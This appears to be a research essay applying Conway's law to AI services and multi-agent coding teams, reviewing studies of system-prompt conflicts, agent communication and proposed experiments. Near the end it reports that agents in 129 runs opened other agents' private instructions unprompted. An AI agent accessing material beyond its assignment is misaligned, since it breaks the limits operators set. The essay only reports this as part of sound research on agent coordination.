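| Connected tool | Tools from outside vendors have few dependencies on the rest of the service | Actions that often have to change together belong to different vendors' tools |
| Permissions and data | Departments whose records depend on each other have close ties | A service loses access at the edge of a department, although its task continues beyond it |

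### Dependencies that nobody negotiated

Conway's argument applies least well to a trained network. He reasoned that two components can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface. Training, however, adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its errors on examples. If errors fall when one group of weights depends on another, training tends to create that dependency, whether or not any designers have agreed on it.

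Conway's formula also needs a rule that maps each component to the group that designed it, but no group designed a particular cluster of weights. If everyone who worked on the training counted as the designer of every part, the formula would hold for any network. This is the same trivial solution that Matsutani and colleagues acknowledged.

Developers still divide the work around the network. A laboratory might have separate teams to collect conversations for training, collect computer code, run the final stage of training and evaluate the result. Conway's argument applies to whatever these teams have to agree on, such as file formats or which abilities to test. The organization could also affect the model's behavior. If one team writes the example answers for conversation, another writes those for code, and they never compare them, the model may be cautious in one setting and careless in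 the other.

Training can also create dependencies between teams that share no interface. Conversation data and code data change the same weights, so new conversations might make the model worse at writing code. In ordinary software, a good division into modules lets most pairs of teams ignore each other. If any team's data can affect every other team's results, every pair of teams may need to coordinate. Thompson would call this reciprocal interdependence and expect the laboratory to put the teams into one close group. That is again an inference from human organizations, but researchers could check it by comparing laboratories that train one general model with those that train several small ones.

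They would need a new way to fill in the design structure matrix, because nobody can read these dependencies from the code. They could retrain the shared model for one service and then test the others. If extra training on refunds lowers the accuracy of repair schedules from 90% to 84%, the repair service depends on the refund service through the model. If the developer changes only the written instructions for refunds, the other two services should not change. The same three services can therefore be tightly connected or nearly independent, depending on how the developer adapts them.

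### Separate products on one model

Drexler wanted independent services partly so that they could check each other. He suggested that some services could propose plans while others looked for flaws, and he considered diversity among AI systems essential for such checks.

Using one model for both jobs can remove much of this benefit. Suppose the service that decides on refunds misreads 1 in 100 complaints, and a second service that checks its decisions has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both misread the same complaint once in 10,000 cases. If both use the same model and always make the same mistakes, this happens once in 100 cases, and the second check adds nothing. Real services would probably fall between these two rates. The experiment with 27 students showed that even separate builders can make related mistakes.

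In his 2023 update, Drexler answered that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and instructions. This may reduce the overlap, but a buyer can learn little about how much remains from the number of products on sale. The buyer would have to give both services the same difficult cases and count the errors they share.

Products that share a model can still have real boundaries between them. Parnas treated a module as a responsibility rather than a piece of the finished program. Barnett similarly argues that labor can be modular even though human assistants are highly general. If the operator can change how refunds work without changing how repairs work, the boundary between those two services is functional for that kind of change, even though a new version of the model would affect both.

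Barnett and his readers also disagreed about how many AI systems there were. One commenter argued that millions of identical copies of GPT-4 should count as one system, and that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models instead of Drexler's modular economy. Another remembered Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of the DeepMind building. In his report, Drexler likewise describes the proposal as compatible with both centralized and decentralized development, so the services could divide by function even if one firm made them all.

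A third commenter asked who would turn general models into products for thousands of different uses. If the model's maker built all of them, it would need so many product teams that they would start to behave like separate firms, with the maker as their government. Organizational boundaries would then reappear inside the company, at the product level. This is speculation, but it follows the reasoning of Conway's account of why large systems disintegrate.

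### Contradictory instructions in coding agents

Developers also shape a general model through a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Unlike the weights, these instructions have human authors, so Conway's argument should apply to them more directly.

Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined the system prompts of three AI coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In a 1,490-line version of the Claude Code prompt, he labeled 21 conflicts, repetitions and similar problems by hand. The four he rated critical all involved a tool for keeping a to-do list. A general section required the model to always use the tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code prohibited it. The rule that the model must read a file before editing it appeared in three places with slightly different wording, so anyone changing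 it would have to find all three.

Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from separate modules, two of which worked as intended alone but conflicted when combined. One let users save preferences. The other summarized long conversations to save space, but its fixed format had no field for saved preferences, so they would disappear from the summary. Google fixed a different fault in the summarizing module, but as of February 2026 the format still had no such field. This gap resembles the missing link between the docks and billing.

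Mason describes the pattern as Conway's law in a new medium and writes that the Claude Code prompt reads like the work of separate teams. But he had only the text of the prompts and no data on who wrote which part. Elsewhere he says that the conflicting sections came from different teams "or at different times", so one person could have written them all and forgotten what the earlier ones said. The to-do list conflict could also be a general rule and a badly worded exception.

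Some tensions probably come from the job itself. All three prompts included instructions to keep working until the task was finished and to ask before acting on an ambiguous request. Three firms are unlikely to have had the same gap between the same two teams. A useful coding assistant has to act without constant supervision and avoid doing damage, so anyone who writes its instructions has to balance the two.

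Researchers could settle some of these cases by checking the change history. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have public code repositories, so a researcher could look up who wrote two conflicting instructions and whether either author had reviewed the other's work. For example, Mason found that one Gemini rule required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limited replies to fewer than three lines. If the same person wrote both rules, a lack of communication between teams cannot explain the conflict.

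### When services copy the customer

Conway's law concerns the organization that designs a system, but services may also copy the organization that uses it. Li, Zhang and O'Brien (2013) argued this in *Towards Technology Independent Strategies for SOA Implementations*, which covers an older way of building company software from separate services. Outside firms usually build such software, but it has to fit the customer's business. The services would therefore be grouped the way the customer's company is, such as by department or by product line. A company with many layers of management would also have more layers of services that control other services. The argument is based on how such projects work, not on measurements.

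It may also be less of an alternative to Conway's law than it seems. Li and colleagues note that customers are closely involved from the first requirements to the finished system. If the customer's departments help design the services, they are part of the design organization, and Conway would expect the design to reflect how those departments communicate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* that companies usually assemble AI systems along existing organizational boundaries, though they do not measure how often this happens. In their description, a business unit owns the result, developers write the workflow, a platform team looks after the models, an operations team runs the computers and data managers control access. A single task may cross all of these boundaries.

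Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping four areas of responsibility distinct, even if one team handles several of them. Their reason is partly functional, because the areas change at different speeds. By their estimate, a business task may change within hours or weeks, the software that governs each run within days or months, and the computing infrastructure and the rules for data over weeks or years. Parnas would also separate decisions that are likely to change from those that are not. But Liu and colleagues have not yet tested their central hypothesis that a company can add new abilities and new computing capacity without either disturbing the other.

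In the bicycle scheme, suppose the maintenance department owns the lock records and the finance department owns the payment records. Maintenance paid for the AI service that answers riders' questions, so the service has access to the lock records. When a rider reports a jammed lock, the service can confirm the fault but cannot issue a refund. This boundary comes from the operator's departments, since the model could easily do both tasks and a single vendor may supply the whole service.

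Researchers could compare customers of one vendor to tell whether an AI product's divisions copy the customer's organization or the developer's. If the same product is divided differently at a company organized by department and at one organized by product line, the vendor's teams cannot explain the difference. If the divisions are the same everywhere, they come from the vendor or from the task. Some divisions between departments are worth copying. For example, a repair service does not need riders' card numbers, and denying it access to them limits the damage if something goes wrong.

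### Applying the boundary tests

Researchers can check whether few dependencies cross a boundary, whether independent builders draw it in the same place, and whether it moves when the organization changes.

The first test is easiest to apply to tools, because their interfaces are usually explicit. Suppose a lock company's connector reports faults and orders spare parts, while a payment company's connector issues refunds and prepares tax reports. Researchers could record which of these four actions must change together. If a new fault code often requires a new refund rule but never affects the ordering of parts, the boundary between the two connectors follows the vendors. A language model can often handle a renamed field that would break ordinary software, so researchers should count only changes that cause extra work.

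The three laboratories that Barnett's commenter mentioned provide a rough version of the second test. All three had concentrated on a large general model, which suggests that the tasks do not each require a separate model. The laboratories' models do many of the same things, so the boundaries between them are mostly organizational. However, the laboratories read the same research and compete for the same customers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

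Mason's three prompts, by contrast, differ by developer even though the assistants do similar jobs. Claude Code had one long document, Codex CLI had a short and simple one of 298 lines, and Gemini CLI had 245 lines assembled from modules. The task evidently did not determine how developers divided the instructions. Their organizations may not have determined it either, since even the four similar teams in the Norwegian experiment produced quite different designs.

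The reorganization test could work better for AI products than for older software, because developers can quickly redraw boundaries in written instructions. Between two versions of Claude Code, the prompt went from no sections to 12, and tool definitions fell from 35% of it to 13% as developers moved them elsewhere. Mason has no information on whether any teams changed at the same time, so this doesn't test Conway's law. If a laboratory merged two product teams for unrelated reasons and the old boundary in the instructions survived for a year, the effort of rewriting them would be a poor explanation. A boundary between trained models could survive much longer simply because retraining is expensive.

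### What competition can correct

The best argument that services will divide by function is that customers can choose between them. A firm that sells one service to handle both a jammed lock and the refund has an advantage over a firm that makes the operator buy two services and connect them. General models strengthen this argument because a small firm can adapt an existing model to a new combination of tasks instead of training its own. Shimano's integrated gears show how quickly customers can abandon an old division once a different one works better. But applying this to AI is an inference from the bicycle industry, where products change much more slowly.

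Competition may also remove boundaries instead of improving them, as it did with Shimano. If Shah is right about end-to-end training, the most useful AI products may have fewer internal divisions than Drexler expected, even where the divisions would make sense to a human manager.

The best argument that services will divide by developer is that firms control things their rivals cannot copy. A payment company, for example, can give its own AI assistant full access to its records and let competitors' assistants read only some of them. Customers might then prefer the payment company's assistant for refunds even if another firm's assistant is better at the task as a whole. Developers can also repeat the mistake Ford made with its modules and sell separate services before anyone knows how the tasks depend on each other.

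Competition can favor a way of dividing AI services only if some firm offers it. For trained models, the cost of training limits how many firms can try a different division. Products and written instructions are much cheaper to change, so mistakes in how they are divided should be easier to correct. Connections to tools depend on whoever owns the tool or the data behind it. Permissions often depend on the customer. If the customer's finance department will not let an AI service issue refunds, switching to a better vendor will not change that.

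## What happens when AI agents build the software

Suppose the bicycle-hire firm hands each team's programming to an AI coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests until it marks the task as finished. Conway's argument assumes that designers have to communicate to agree on an interface, and that their communication paths are harder to change than their designs. The first assumption still seems mostly right for agents, but the second is much weaker.

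Two agents can work from different information even if they run the same model. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Loosely-Structured Software* that an agent works at each step from a limited selection of files, instructions and notes, which the surrounding software puts together for it.

Agents given separate instructions know different things, even when both can read all the code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 pairs of requested changes to existing programs. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants it sorted in descending order. Their agents rewrite the same line, and each version meets its own developer's request but not the other's.

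When a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests in a pair, it satisfied both in 62% of the pairs that competed for the same code and 86% of the pairs that had to share an interface. When two agents each received one request and did not know about each other, they satisfied both in 16% and 57% of those pairs, respectively. Letting the agents exchange messages closed only a small part of this gap. They usually discussed the right subject, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

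The biggest change is how easily the builders can communicate. An operator can open a communication path between two agents by changing a setting, and one agent can write a file that all the others read. Copies of one model may also make the same choice without discussing it, because they have the same training. If communication paths are this easy to change, software built by agents should copy its builders' organization less than software built by people does, and the design should have more influence on which agents communicate.

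### Two agents that could not talk

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested what happens when agents cannot communicate. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class, which groups data with functions that use it. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate functions of the class, and a script joined their code without adjusting it.

Neither agent saw the code that sets up the shared data, and their instructions conflicted. One had to store data in lists, which keep items in order, and the other in dictionaries, which let code look items up by name. If one agent saves rides in a list and the other looks them up by rider, the class will fail even if each function is reasonable on its own.

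Chacón Sartori varied how much the specification told the agents. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class. It could see the setup code and had no instructions about lists or dictionaries. The table gives the average share of tests the finished classes passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, named data structures and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
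| The same without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that named no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A fuller specification partly made up for the agents' lack of communication. When it specified adding an item to a particular list, both agents used a list, whatever their instructions. But the extra detail helped the single agent about as much, so the gap stayed at roughly 30 to 35 percentage points. The gap was similar with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

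This gap has several causes. In a follow-up with 50 tasks, Chacón Sartori showed the setup code to some of the pairs and hid it from some of the single agents. Seeing the code added 11 to 15 points. Using one agent instead of two added another 16 to 20, which Chacón Sartori attributes to the difficulty of coordinating. But the pairs always had opposite instructions and the single agents never did, so the 16 to 20 points include the harm from conflicting instructions. Two agents without such instructions might have chosen the same data structure more often.

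The way the experiment divided the work also made coordination hard. Alternate functions of one class usually share data, so the division between the agents didn't match any division in the code. Parnas would have given the data to one agent and let the other use it through a few agreed functions. The experiment shows how much a poor division can hurt the results when agents can't communicate, but it doesn't show how well they would do with a good one.

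Chacón Sartori then asked another agent to merge code that two agents had written from names and inputs alone. When the merging agent had the same bare specification, the merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests. When it had the full specification, they passed 88.9%, about as many as classes written by a single agent. Adding a list of the conflicts between the two halves made no difference with the bare specification and lowered the pass rate to 82.3% with the full one.

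Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to repair the damage. That is true here, but the merging agent could see the whole class and rewrite whatever didn't fit. It was in effect a single designer, so its success is little evidence that a specification lets several designers work separately.

### How contacts change as the team grows

When AI agents can talk to each other, some pairs talk more than others. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file use of Claude agents that wrote small Python programs, alone or in teams, over 1,902 runs. In one task, the researchers split the specification of a single function into four parts and distributed them among the agents, who had to piece it together. In the other, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps in a chain where each step used the previous step's output.

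Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as contacts if either had sent the other at least two messages. The table shows the average number of contacts per agent.

| Agents in the team | Most contacts possible | Shared specification | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |
| 16 | 15 | not tested | 0.28 |

On the shared specification, almost every agent messaged almost every other agent. The figure for eight agents is partly due to overstaffing, because the specification had only four parts. The four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, since they had to ask the others for everything. On the chain, agents mostly needed to communicate with their neighbors, and the network was much sparser.

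The figure of 0.28 contacts overstates how isolated the sixteen agents were, each of which handled one step of a longer chain. A team of eight on the same chain sent an average of 34.6 messages to named agents and 12.3 broadcasts to the whole team. With sixteen agents, named messages fell to 12.2 and broadcasts rose to 34.0, and 12 of the 20 teams used only broadcasts. The agents also passed their work along in files. The number of possible pairs rose from 28 to 120, but total messages stayed at about 47. Conway's warning that communication grows much faster than the team therefore applies less to agents that can address everyone at once.

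Requiring agents to coordinate through files does not always reduce how much they write. When Destefanis and Aste imposed this rule on teams of eight, the agents wrote 42% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the shared specification. On the chain they wrote 10% more, because they had already been using files there.

These results describe how the agents communicated, but they don't show that the architecture of the programs followed from it. The researchers had divided the work before the agents sent any messages, and they tested whether the finished programs worked but didn't measure the dependencies inside them. The dense and sparse networks came from different tasks, so the task shaped the communication, as Thompson would expect. Evidence for Conway's law would have to come from experiments that keep the task the same and vary the communication.

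One result comes closer, because it shows the division of work affecting the product. Teams of two agents and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs at an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The fault was always between the step that calculated tax and the step that formatted the invoice, over whether to round at each step or once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps. All ten teams of eight discussed rounding, but none settled the question. The boundary between agents evidently caused a fault at an interface, though the program was still the same chain of eight steps.

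### Star and ring teams

*OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varied which agents could message each other. In their star teams, a lead agent exchanged messages with two coders, who could not message each other. In their ring teams, an analyst could message only a coder, the coder only a tester, and the tester only the analyst. The teams ran the same model on the same 36 tasks, which involved changing existing programs.

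The researchers measured whether every teammate did any work (which they call adherence), whether the team solved the task, and how many tokens it used. The ring teams also had different instructions from the basic star teams. Their analysts had to leave the coding to the coder, while the lead agents in the basic star teams could do everything themselves. It is fairer to compare the ring teams with star teams whose leads also had to delegate.

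| Team | Every teammate worked | Tasks solved | Typical tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, free to delegate | 47.2% | 75.0% | 3.05 million |
| Star, required to delegate | 91.7% | 72.2% | 4.04 million |
| Ring, required to delegate | 91.7% | 63.9% | 4.21 million |

With similar instructions, the difference in adherence disappears. The teams still differ by three solved tasks, but when the researchers ran a single agent twice without changing anything, its results differed on five tasks. On a larger set of 72 tasks, the star teams that had to delegate solved 42 and the ring teams solved 37, which is too close to show that either arrangement is better. The teams also had different roles, so the shape of the network was not the only difference between them.

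Hsu and colleagues did not measure the structure of the code, and agents changing an existing program may have few architectural decisions to make. They did measure adherence, though, and in more than half of the runs with a basic star team, at least one teammate had no recorded work. A diagram of which agents may talk can therefore be as poor a guide to their actual communication as a firm's organization chart.

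### The augmented Conway hypothesis

In a firm, people still decide what the agents work on, so human and agent organization may both affect the software. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes extending Conway's idea to cover both. Its "Augmented Conway Effect hypothesis" is that how agents distribute work and information helps explain the structure of software, even after researchers account for which people talk to each other.

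| Graph | What it records | Example from the bicycle scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Human communication | Which people talk to each other | The dock and app programmers meet every week |
| Agent delegation | Who gives work to which agent | One agent assigns both the docks and billing work |
| Context dependency | Which work relies on which information | Two agents use the same description of a ride |
| Software dependency | Which parts depend on each other or change together | A jammed lock triggers a refund |

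The points in these graphs represent different things, such as people, agents and pieces of code, so researchers would first have to convert them to a common set, such as the program's modules. They could then use human communication alone to predict which modules depend on each other, and check whether adding delegation and shared context improves the prediction. Suppose the dock and billing programmers never meet, but their agents read the same notes, and one agent adds the missing refund. Researchers would have no reason to expect the resulting link between the dock and billing modules from the human graph, but they would from the context graph.

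Wang and Liu present the hypothesis as part of a research agenda and have not tested it. They suggest measuring outcomes such as rework, defects and conflicts between changes.

Even a clear improvement in the prediction wouldn't establish the direction of influence. A programmer may give the docks and billing to one agent because they already depend on each other, and an agent may read the billing code because the docks already use it. Accounting for human communication doesn't solve this problem. Many of the proposed outcomes also can't show that designers missed a better architecture, a limit they share with the outcomes used in studies of socio-technical congruence.

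### Job titles for agents

Some developers organize agents like the staff of a small company. In ChatDev, for example, agents play executives, programmers, testers and designers. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this copies human divisions of labor without the reasons for them.

People divide software into modules and jobs partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A language model can take in far more text, but it keeps no memory of its own between sessions. A boundary that saves a person's attention may therefore just hide information that an agent needs. When a "developer" agent hands work to a "tester" agent, it has to condense what it has worked out into a message, and the tester has to reconstruct the rest.

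Wang and colleagues imagine a customer who makes a vague request. An agent acting as product manager turns it into a detailed but mistaken specification, a developer agent builds the program to that specification, and a tester agent confirms that the two match. In a human company, someone who remembered earlier decisions might have objected. The researchers would prefer to let agents see the whole program and coordinate through signals stored with the code.

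Their argument is conceptual, and their examples are invented. It also overstates how much the case for modules depends on human memory, since information hiding also makes a program easier to change, whoever writes the code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such benefits. Large contexts also have problems. Zhang and colleagues consider irrelevant material in an agent's context a main source of failure.

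The narrower claim that a job title by itself does little has better evidence. When Destefanis and Aste named one agent as coordinator, messages did not concentrate on it and success did not reliably improve. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026), AI agents wrote and reviewed software designs, which other models scored out of 5. The designs averaged 4.49 with a general reviewer running the designer's own model, 4.55 with three reviewers specializing in security, scalability and reliability, and 4.61 with a general reviewer running another company's model. Using a different model helped slightly more than using different titles. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) likewise argues that roles are only part of the problem, because agents that share code also need ways to isolate, combine and check their work.

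The main defense of human-style roles is that people need to understand who is responsible. If the bicycle scheme starts refunding every ride twice, the operator has to know who approved the rule and who can stop it. Wang and colleagues accept that familiar roles help with this where people and agents work together, but they object to using them to organize the agents' internal work.

Wang and Liu separate doing the work from having the authority to accept its remaining risks. In their example, an online shop adds a new status for orders that expire before the customer pays. Agents can finish all the code, but the change isn't complete until the people responsible for orders and those responsible for payments both accept it. Somebody has to decide, for instance, what happens if a payment arrives after the order has expired. Wang and Liu also cite a study of 448 developers at Microsoft, in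 which people accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf.

The two positions are compatible if the lines of responsibility don't have to match the divisions between agents. One agent could write both the docks and billing software while two managers approve its changes. But the approvals could still influence the design, because people have a reason to avoid linking docks and billing if a link needs two signatures and a change within the docks software needs only one. The software might then still be divided along human boundaries, even if the agents didn't need them.

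### The missing experiment

None of these researchers gave agents the same task under different communication graphs and then measured the dependencies in the resulting code. Kanamarlapudi and K came closest. They compared 12 ways of organizing agents on eight design tasks, using scores that covered module structure and the direction of dependencies. Merging three separately written designs lowered the module structure scores by 0.10 to 0.23 points. But the merging agent reduced about 25,000 tokens of input to around 5,000, so compression may have lowered the scores more than separation did. The agents also wrote descriptions of software rather than code, and a model scored those descriptions, which is a poor substitute for counting dependencies.

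An experiment could use the bicycle scheme. Each team would have four agents running the same model, and each agent would own one component: the bicycles, the docks, the app or billing. Every team would get the same description of what riders and the operator need, but no list of interfaces, so that several architectures could meet the requirements. For example, a jammed lock might report to billing directly or through the app.

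The researchers would then randomly decide which agents could talk to each other. All six pairs could talk in some teams, only some pairs in others, and none in the rest. Ownership, instructions and token limits would stay the same across teams. They would also vary which pairs could not talk, since the agents building some components may need to talk directly more than others.

Afterwards they would extract the dependencies from the code and fill in a design structure matrix for each team. Propagation cost would show whether teams with fewer paths built more modular programs overall. For Conway's argument, the more important comparison is link by link:

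$$\text{effect} = P(\text{dependency} \mid \text{path}) - P(\text{dependency} \mid \text{no path})$$

Suppose the docks and billing have a direct dependency in 60 of 100 programs when the agents building them can talk, but in only 20 of 100 when they cannot. That difference of 40 percentage points means the boundary between them is at least partly organizational. If the docks and the app have a direct dependency in 95 of 100 programs either way, it probably follows from the task. If the bicycles and billing rarely have one even when their agents can talk, the boundary between them is probably functional.

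An experiment that removes communication paths between agents would also need to block their access to each other's files. In 129 of Destefanis and Aste's main runs, agents opened another agent's private instructions without being asked to. Researchers could test the effect of shared files separately, and should also record whether agents used the communication paths they had.

Each arrangement would need many repetitions because results can vary widely. Destefanis and Aste ran one arrangement in two sets of ten, and the average number of messages was 31.4 in one set and 2.0 in the other. The analysis should include programs that don't work, because a team may fail because it needed a link and could not agree on one. After the first version, the researchers could ask for a new feature that suits a different architecture. This would test Conway's belief that designers rarely go back and choose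 a better concept.

Such an experiment would be practical with agents. Chacón Sartori's merging experiment cost $3.54, whereas the Norwegian researchers had to hire four companies to get four versions of one system. Larger programs would cost much more, but researchers could still afford to run hundreds of randomly assigned agent teams, which would be too expensive with software companies.

The results would apply most directly to agents. People bring friendships, careers and old habits to their work, and they can't change whom they talk to as easily as agents can. If the agents were copies of one model, they might also guess each other's choices correctly, which could hide an effect. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with teams that mix models from different developers.
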